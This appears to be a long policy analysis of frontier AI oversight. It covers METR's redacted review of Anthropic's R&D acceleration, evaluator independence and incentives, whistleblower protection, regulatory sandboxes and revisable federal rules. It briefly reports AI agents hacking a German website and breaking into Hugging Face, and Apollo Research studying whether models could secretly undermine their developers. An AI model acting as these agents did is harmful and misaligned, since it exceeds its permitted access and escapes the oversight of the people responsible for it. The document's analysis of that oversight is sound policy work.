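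The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

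METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if progress sped up from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. AI could not yet do the most important parts of training a model by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. The finding covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

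METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

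This is unusually direct evidence that a lab gave the public a more reassuring account than the one it kept to itself. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and nothing public shows that a legislator relied on the August report. But finding the discrepancy required reading both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

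### A conclusion without its grounds

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. It had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers are therefore better informed than the regulator in Dye's model, who cannot tell whether a silent firm has any evidence.

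Outsiders still can't check the reasoning. This matters because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's own team had some disagreements about it, and another competent reader might have settled on a different number.

Both parties had reasons to accept these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said it made these redactions to avoid accelerating other developers. This is partly a safety argument, since a recipe for faster AI research would speed up careless labs too. METR got what it called unprecedented access to internal data. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having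 on these terms.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is less comfortable with private evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. An accountant can approve a company's books without publishing every invoice because other accountants know which rules to apply. An evaluator of AI risk must rely much more on judgment, and outsiders need to see the evidence to tell whether that judgment is good.

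On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report or a justification for each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, but regarded this as a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

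Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises to keep it secret. Anthropic could still worry about leaks and about setting a precedent for every other legislature. It could address the worry about leaks by letting a few members or a technical adviser read the report in a secure room.

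White's letter also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If a legislature capped a lab's progress at 1.5 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would exceed the cap by METR's main measure (1.9) but comply by the calculation that includes other developers' models (1.4). To choose between the measures, drafters would want the evidence that METR relied on most, as well as the analysis of bottlenecks that Mowshowitz reports Anthropic removed. Anthropic would then be proposing a rule while holding the information needed to write it. There is no sign that it made the redactions for that purpose, but drafters would lack the information either way.

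Legislators also cannot treat the finding as an admission against the company's interest. Rapid progress may attract investors as well as alarm voters, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared.

METR's conclusion is enough to justify holding hearings or requiring every lab to measure its acceleration in the same way, but it is a weak basis for putting a number in a statute. Mowshowitz endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's consent. A legislature could also appoint a second reviewer to examine the full evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion and whether the public version is misleading. As a partial precedent, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025.

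### The September accord and its deadlines

Independent evaluation became part of American policy, but not law, at the end of September 2026. After a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls on their models, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

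The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. (SpaceX now appears in the list in place of xAI.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed to do:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
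- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

A company that missed all these dates would break no law. The last promise is especially soft because the White House said the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies also committed to a deadline for hiring an auditor, but not for the audit itself. A lab could sign a contract on December 30 and release several models before the auditor finished anything.

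Some duties are binding under state law or contract. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the safety framework it has published, so an audit promised in that framework would be easier to enforce than one promised at the White House. A contract between a lab and an evaluator also binds both parties, but legislators have no standing to enforce or change it.

The December deadline may change little at the two labs that already work with outside evaluators. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers the agreements valuable but weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's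 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an outside evaluation depends on its contract. A team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, and a formal confirmation gives the public a statement to hold the company to. But the rule also lets the company hold back the awkward details most likely to come out in conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may at least say so.

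### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's stated criteria for independence include that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company. Its leaked draft bill would let labs choose and pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition does not cover future contracts, so an evaluator that reports unfavorable results may still expect the lab to hire someone more lenient the next year.

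The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many plants there had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they made several changes at once:

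- The regulator's side assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants with more truthful auditors also cut their pollution.

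Because the experiment made all the changes at once, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. A simple example suggests why they work better together. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a lab and thinks a damning report would raise its chance of losing next year's contract by 50 percentage points. Submitting that report would then cost it $1 million on average. If the regulator rechecks one report in ten and takes away a licence worth $5 million from any evaluator that hid a problem, hiding one costs $500,000 on average, so the evaluator still gains by doing it. If the regulator assigns the work and a central fund pays for it, the report no longer affects next year's income, and occasional rechecks are enough to deter a false one.

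Labs could pay into such a fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power. But evaluators also depend on labs for access to their models. METR takes no fees for its evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models. It still needs their permission, and a lab that dislikes one assessment can decline the next. A law that assigned evaluators would therefore have to give them a right of access. Otherwise, labs would keep much of their influence over evaluators even after losing control of payment.

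The result from the Gujarat plants would be weaker for AI because some AI evaluations are harder to recheck. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant by an agreed method, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A disagreement on a recheck would therefore not prove that either had lied. Rechecks would work best for facts with clear answers, such as a benchmark score or whether the evaluator saw a particular log.

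Random assignment also requires several competent evaluators to choose from. METR has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it lists a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office. If its methods miss a risk, labs and regulators may miss it too. A lab could also compromise an evaluator's independence by trying to buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

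If evaluators needed a licence, a regulator could bar dishonest ones by revoking it. Licensing could also require technical skill, secure handling of secrets, and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff join a lab they have assessed. But officials could use licences to exclude evaluators they dislike, and the brief tenure of CAISI's director shows that politics can affect this field. Strict entry requirements would also reduce the already small number of evaluators. A legislature might begin with temporary licences under published criteria, and let evaluators appeal if they lose one.

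### Employees as a check on the lab and the auditor

A well-intentioned evaluator can still look in the wrong place. Employees may know that a lab left a training run out of the records it supplied, or fixed a monitoring system the week before the evaluator arrived. The *New York Times* obtained company emails for its September story about ignored safety warnings at OpenAI, which suggests that such facts tend to come out when reporters obtain internal documents.

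SB 53's whistleblower protection for safety staff may not extend to an engineer on another team who notices that an auditor received incomplete logs, though other employment laws might help. It probably does not cover an evaluator's staff working in the lab's building either, because it applies to the lab's own employees. These evaluators may be the first to see that a redaction hides something important, and they have usually signed confidentiality agreements. A statute could protect anyone with authorised access to a lab's systems and override any contract that would prevent them from reporting to the regulator.

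In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This gap is especially important in early rulemaking, because an employee who knows that a lab gave drafters a misleadingly narrow account of its next model may be unable to name a law the lab broke. A protected channel to the legislature or the regulator would need to cover information relevant to a pending rule as well as violations of an existing one.

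Employees also have a lot to lose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same percentage of California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be at most $300,000, while a lab researcher may hold shares worth millions. If only eight people knew about a problem, the lab can often guess who reported it. Rules that prevent the company from cancelling shares or firing staff in retaliation would be worth more to such an employee than a reward.

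## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm may test a product for a limited time under relaxed or specially adapted rules. Outside evaluators see only what a lab agrees to show them, and a sandbox gives the lab a reason to show more. Financial regulators popularized the idea, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since written it into AI law.

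### How a trial runs

Suppose a company has software that can renew routine prescriptions, in a state where only a licensed clinician may do so. The company applies to the authority that runs the sandbox, describing the product, the rule that stands in its way, the likely benefits and its plan for dealing with mistakes. If the authority accepts, the two sides agree on terms, such as 2,000 patients, a short list of medicines and a doctor who checks a sample of the renewals. For a year, the state does not enforce the licensing rule against the company as long as it keeps to the terms, and officials can inspect its records. The authority then writes an exit report on what happened, and the company must comply with the ordinary law or stop. Utah has admitted the company Doctronic to streamline prescription refills, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

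The company gets to market sooner, is less likely to be fined and learns how officials interpret the law. The authority sees a real product in use before it has to write a general rule. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) lists better policy as one of three main benefits, along with help for innovators and safer products for consumers.

Keeping a trial small protects the public but limits what officials can learn. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users has an 82% chance of ending without a single case.

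### What the British evidence measures

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016, for firms with new financial technology (fintech). By August 2022, sandboxes existed in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether admission to the British sandbox helped firms raise money. Because firms entered at different times, the study could compare the change in a firm's funding after entry with the change at firms not in the sandbox at that point. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50% (for example, from 10% to 15%). They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

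Because the FCA chose which firms to admit, comparing them with all other firms might only show that it picked good ones. The staggered timing allows a fairer comparison with firms that passed the same selection but entered later. This method works less well if firms tended to apply just when they were about to raise money anyway.

The effect, whatever its size, benefits firms. Investors may pay more for a company because its legal position is clearer, even if the regulator has learned nothing. Hellmann and colleagues found positive effects on the wider fintech industry, but those also benefit business. Neither result supports the claim that sandboxes lead to better rules. To test that claim, researchers would have to list the rules that changed after a trial, trace each change to something officials saw in the trial, and get an independent judgment of whether the new rule was better. They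 would also need to know which rules changed in similar countries without a sandbox.

### Official approval and selected firms

Critics argue that sandboxes lend official approval to risky products and favour the firms that officials select. The law professor Hilary Allen makes this case in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), as do Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2022). Brown and Piroska call the first problem "riskwashing", because a product can look safer simply for having been in the sandbox.

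The British funding results fit this criticism quite well. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that fintech firms often struggle to raise capital because investors know less than the founders do and cannot predict how regulators will treat the product. Admission to a sandbox would reassure investors on both points. That advantage is fair if the regulator examined the product closely, but unfair if it mainly picked applicants with good lawyers.

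Lawmakers have tried to answer both complaints. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) provides that participation "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the state." In the EU, *Article 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to use transparent and fair selection criteria, decide within three months and admit small firms for free.

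A disclaimer is a weak remedy, because investors and customers can still draw their own conclusions from a firm's admission to the sandbox. European law also gives participants something close to partial approval. Under the AI Act, the bodies that check compliance must take a sandbox exit report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment. The report would not legally count as a declaration that the product complies under the Commission's draft rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. Publishing what officials learned would better address the complaint about favouritism, since rivals could then use the same guidance.

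### The AI versions

The EU's rules on sandboxes are in Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act. Each member state must set up at least one sandbox or share one with others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2, 2027. Many countries needed the extra year. In August 2025, only Spain had a working AI sandbox, five states were building one and four had said they intended to build one, according to legal scholar Deirdre Ahern's count, cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission's detailed rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on them.

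In the United States, Utah and Texas have sandbox programmes in force. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has provided for a sandbox since January 2026, and Utah's amended law took effect in May 2026. The U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, would create a federal programme under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It had not passed by February 2026, according to AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*.

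| | EU | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Any provider of an AI system that meets the published criteria | Firms with the skill, money and risk plan to run a limited trial | Anyone approved by the state's information department and the relevant agency | Firms under federal jurisdiction that have, or plan, a US business |
| What the authority relaxes | Fines under the AI Act, if the firm follows the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | State laws or rules named in the agreement, for example through lower fines or time to fix a violation | Licensing and other state rules, but not the state's core AI prohibitions | Federal rules and guidance named in the waiver |
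| Longest term | Set for each project; extendable | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 months | 36 months; extendable for good cause | 2 years, renewable four times |
| What the firm reports | Whatever the plan requires; the authority writes an exit report | Whatever the agreement requires; the state also audits | Performance, risk reduction and users' feedback, every quarter | Harmful incidents within 72 hours, plus reports near the start, middle and end |
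| What others learn | Public annual reports by the authorities | Yearly findings and proposed laws, for a legislative committee | Yearly results and proposed changes to the law, for the legislature | Yearly report to Congress naming the participants, plus a list of rules to amend or repeal |

The EU's regulatory sandboxes give firms only limited relief from the rules. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, participants avoid fines but remain liable for any damage they do to others, and the authority can stop a test if there is no adequate way to reduce a significant risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 59* also lets a firm developing a system in the public interest, for example to detect disease, reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The firm must show that anonymous data would not work, keep the personal data isolated and delete them afterwards, and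 the authority must publish a short summary of the project.

National authorities must publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents, lessons learned and possible revisions to the Act. The detailed evidence is easier to keep private, because an exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree, and even the Commission needs the firm's consent to read it. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that companies might choose the least strict national sandbox. If they did, stricter authorities would have fewer firms to learn from.

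Utah's office sets a "learning agenda" of subjects it wants to study, which gives it some control over what it finds out. It can also sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing law applies to a product without waiving any requirements. Besides Doctronic, it has made agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with Dentacor, for a product that helps diagnose dental conditions.

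The federal bill would go furthest. A company could get a waiver for up to ten years in total, a length that consumer groups opposed in NCLC's *Letter opposing S.2750*. Each agency whose rule the company wanted waived would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If an agency missed the deadline, the White House office would presume that it did not object. This would apply even if the agency had too few experts to answer a technical application in time, whereas a delay at the FDA keeps a drug off the market. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the same White House office, which could overrule the agency. Consumers would keep their existing right to sue for damages.

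The bill is also designed mostly to show which existing rules could be cut back. Each May, the White House office would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on the list under a fast procedure. The office would also have to list the waivers that agencies had refused and summarise why, which would give Congress some evidence for keeping rules. But the procedure includes no equivalent way to propose new ones.

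Safe operation in a voluntary sandbox trial is weak evidence for repealing a rule. Suppose a rule bars 100 companies from selling a product, and 80 of them would sell a safe version while the other 20 would sell a dangerous one. The 20 know their versions are dangerous and do not apply to the sandbox, because officials would be watching. Ten of the 80 enter, and nobody gets hurt. Repealing the rule would still allow all 20 dangerous versions onto the market.

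### Why a frontier lab would stay out

Each of Utah's agreements concerns a known use, an existing body of health law and a group of users whom officials can follow. A company that wants to sell such a product has a strong reason to apply, because without an agreement the law may block the product or expose the company to penalties.

A lab that has just discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has little reason to apply for a sandbox waiver. It would gain little, since SB 53 does not require it to get permission before releasing a model or using one internally. Applying would also reveal the ability to officials, who might then restrict the model. A lab with a harmless product and a question about the law would be much more likely to apply, so a regulator would learn little from volunteers about the models that worry it most. Firms would decide whether to apply based on what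 they privately know, as they do when choosing from a menu of contracts.

Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office may set up a sandbox for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which could include a lab's own chatbot or coding agent. But the AI Office does not have to create it, labs do not have to enter it, and small and mid-sized companies get priority. The sandbox also covers only the period before a provider puts a system into service. If a lab's internal use counts as putting a system into service, as Kwon and Casper's reading of the Act suggests, a model that staff already use would be too late to enter.

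Speed is a further obstacle, because newer models would appear while a European authority took up to three months to decide on an application.

### What a frontier sandbox would need

Officials could still learn about unreleased models through a sandbox if entry were compulsory. Every large developer could be required to enter a new model when its staff first use it for real work, whatever its training compute. This rule would have given officials six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Automatic entry would also remove the wait for a decision, but the authority would need enough staff to start work at once.

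Existing sandboxes mostly study a product's effects on its users. For a frontier model, a trial of the lab's internal deployment would be more useful. The lab might start with 50 researchers and give the model no access to outside systems, then add users and permissions as officials checked how the model behaved. Officials would need access to the model, including a version without its safeguards, and to records of how the lab was using it.

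The EU's protection from fines would be worth keeping in such a scheme for problems that a lab finds and promptly reports during the trial, because the lab would then have less reason to avoid testing. The protection should not cover hiding results or breaking the agreed limits, and the lab should remain liable to anyone it harms.

The authority would also need a duty to publish what it learned, without giving the lab a veto. It could still delay or omit sensitive details. For each lesson, it could name the relevant clause and say whether the evidence supports tightening it, loosening it or adding a new one. Interpretations should be public too. A lab and a regulator could use something like Utah's joint interpretation agreement to work out what using a model "extensively internally" means, but if they kept the answer private, the lab's rivals could not see the interpretation it was following.

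Publication matters partly because firms in a sandbox get unusual access to the people who write the rules. When Utah launched its programme in 2024, TechBuzz News (2024) quoted a company representative as saying that the more they told officials, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy." The speaker wanted mental health products to be safe and may well have had useful advice. But officials who spend months with one lab's engineers will tend to see the problem as those engineers do. Compulsory entry would also help here, because officials could compare what several labs told them.

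These changes would make the scheme more like supervised testing than the original sandbox, and labs would have reason to object. Britain's fintech firms volunteered for the original sandbox because they expected to gain from it. A frontier lab would give up control over who sees its model and when, in exchange for some protection from fines that are small relative to its revenue.

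## Revisable rules and regulators with their own knowledge

A legislature that expects to get some facts wrong can write a rule that is easy to correct. The benefit depends on whether anyone in government later learns the facts.

### What the power to revise is worth

Suppose lawmakers think there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is highly hazardous. The numbers in this example are made up, but the units could be billions of dollars. If the hazard turns out to be low, a strict rule wastes 10 over five years, or 2 a year. If it turns out to be high, a lax rule allows damage of 40 over the same period, or 8 a year. There is no cost if the rule suits the hazard, meaning a lax rule for a low hazard or a strict rule for a high one.

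If lawmakers can choose only once, the strict rule has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10, or 7, and the lax rule 0.3 × 40, or 12, so they should choose the strict one. Now suppose they can change the rule after a year. If they know by then whether the strict rule is necessary, they can relax it if it isn't and lose only the first year's waste, for an expected cost of 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. If they have a 50% chance of finding out by then, the expected cost is the average of 1.4 and 7, or 4.2. If they never find out, the expected cost stays at 7, and being able to revise the rule doesn't help.

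Slow revision also wastes information. If everyone knew the truth after a year but the rule changed only after three, the expected loss would be 0.7 × 6, which is again 4.2.

The first rule also affects which labs have a reason to disclose what they know. Under a strict rule, a lab with a safe model wants to prove it. If it can, the expected cost falls to 1.4 even when the regulator discovers nothing for itself, because a lab that stays silent remains under the strict rule. Under a lax rule, a lab with bad news has good reason to keep quiet. This is a good argument for starting strict, but current tests often can't prove that a model is safe. The argument also won't persuade someone who puts the chance of a high hazard below 20%, because the lax rule then has the lower expected cost, but that person will need a source of bad news other than the lab.

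News of AI incidents has been slow to reach the public. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of this in September from Reuters, which reported that company officials had known for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Once an incident is known, drafters can respond to it. About a month after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But the Act was still a bill, which is much easier to change than a law.

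### What the bills would let regulators change

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | What the government could require | State laws |
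|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Minimum contents for labs' safety frameworks | Overrides new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the labs | Safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
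| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A licence before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

The July version of FRONTIER relied heavily on later rulemaking. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. One would have set minimum requirements for labs' safety frameworks, and another would have covered licensing for verifiers. The third would have defined when a change to a model counts as a substantial modification, a decision that California's SB 53 largely leaves to the developer.

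The Under Secretary could also have raised the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but not lowered it. That makes sense if the main worry is that cheaper chips will bring more and more harmless models under the law, but it does not address dangerous models that need less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a threshold meant to catch the same capability would have to fall from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise strongly supports the July bill, wants the Under Secretary to be able to move the threshold either way. He thinks it would be even better if a model could also qualify by scoring high enough on tests that the Commerce Department chooses and updates.

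King found another gap in the bill's top tier, which covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue *and* at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on a powerful model and escape the closest scrutiny because it had not yet sold anything. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to get information to the government. Its evaluators would test models before a lab deployed them, internally or publicly, without waiting for a report or an invitation. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, describe it as "built to adapt" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would let CAISI, the federal testing body, make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a limit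 is probably better left to a regulator than written into a statute, because there is no agreed way yet to measure the rate. Evaluators inside several labs could compare measures before the government chose one.

The draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace, the frontier would advance about 13 times in that period. In the example, delaying the strict rule by 18 months raises its expected cost from 7 to 8.5, because the public is exposed to a possibly high hazard in the meantime. Some delay is unavoidable, since the government must hire evaluators and write standards, but it could start testing before the standards were ready.

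Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act's licensing system puts the burden on labs, as drug approval does, but gives them less reason to be open about models they use only internally.

### When Washington overrides the states

If a federal rule is wrong, preemption limits who else can correct it. The June discussion draft that led to FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision, King writes. The July bill overrode fewer kinds of state law, but permanently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block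 unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues call it "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" that none of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws.

The case for preemption is reasonable. King argues that state laws can duplicate one another or conflict, and in the worst case a company would have to build separate products for different states. The July bill's sponsors made the same point about a "patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Leaving the matter to the states also raises a democratic objection, because if labs follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, that state's voters decide for the whole country.

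To see when this case succeeds, suppose Congress adopts the lax rule in the earlier example. If the hazard is high, some state notices and passes the strict rule after a year, and labs follow it nationwide. If the hazard is low, each of ten states has a 10% chance of passing the strict rule by mistake, so the chance that at least one does is 65%.

| Expected cost | Congress or its agency corrects the rule after a year | Nobody in Washington corrects it |
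|---|---|---|
| Federal law overrides the states | 2.4 | 12 |
| States may go further | 6 | 6 |

With these numbers, preemption is better only if the chance that the federal government corrects its mistake is above about 62%. Congress alone seems unlikely to meet that standard. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, as public alarm grew. An agency that can rewrite its rules has a better chance, so the case for overriding the states is stronger for a bill that gives the regulator real power to set standards than for one that doesn't, such as Anthropic's leaked draft. The example may be too favorable to the states, though, because a state will not necessarily notice a hazard within a year. California decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold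 for reporting.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill would have overridden state laws at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. During that time, nobody would have done the work that the states had to stop doing. A better clause would begin preemption when the first federal assessments were complete, and end it after a few years unless Congress renewed it. In the example, a three-year limit reduces the loss from an uncorrected federal mistake from 12 to 7.2.

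A weak first law can block better ones even if it doesn't override any other law, because legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would forestall stronger regulation in this way.

### Arbitrary decisions and later capture

A regulator that can easily change a rule can also change it for bad reasons. An official with SAFE's power to limit capability growth could set a tight limit for a company that had annoyed the president and a loose one for its rival. MONITOR would give officials a say over every release. Companies have already experienced something like this. In August, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's reviews of new models as unpredictable and its standards as opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

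The July version of FRONTIER contained some useful limits on emergency orders. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Commerce Secretary could have renewed a final order only after finding again that the risk was imminent. Each order would have had to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could have demanded a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have borne the burden of proof, and then gone to court. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to win in court before stopping the model. FRONTIER's limits suit orders to stop one model, but they protect companies less well from a regulator that keeps changing its general standards.

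Regulatory capture may come later, and revising rules creates more opportunities for it. Every time a regulator reopens a rule, the companies with the most staff can argue for their changes again. Industry had that advantage with the toxic air pollution rules that Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied, and AI labs could have it too.

Suppose, in the first example, that lobbying sometimes persuades the regulator to relax the strict rule after a year even though the hazard is high. The public then bears four years of damage, or 32. If this happens a quarter of the time when the hazard is high, it adds 0.3 × 0.25 × 32, or 2.4, to the expected cost of 1.4, for a total of 3.8. That is still well below the fixed rule's 7. The fixed rule is better only if the regulator makes this mistake in more than 58% of high-hazard cases, or 29% if the truth about the hazard comes out only half the time. The case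 for discretion is therefore weaker when the regulator is ill-informed. Congress could at least require the regulator to publish the evidence behind each change and the requests it received, so that outsiders could compare them.

### Advisers who disagree

A regulator can also learn more from biased advisers by choosing the right combination of them. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the facts and speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting the less biased one alone. Consulting both does help when their biases are opposed, and letting the first reply to the second can then lead them to reveal everything they know.

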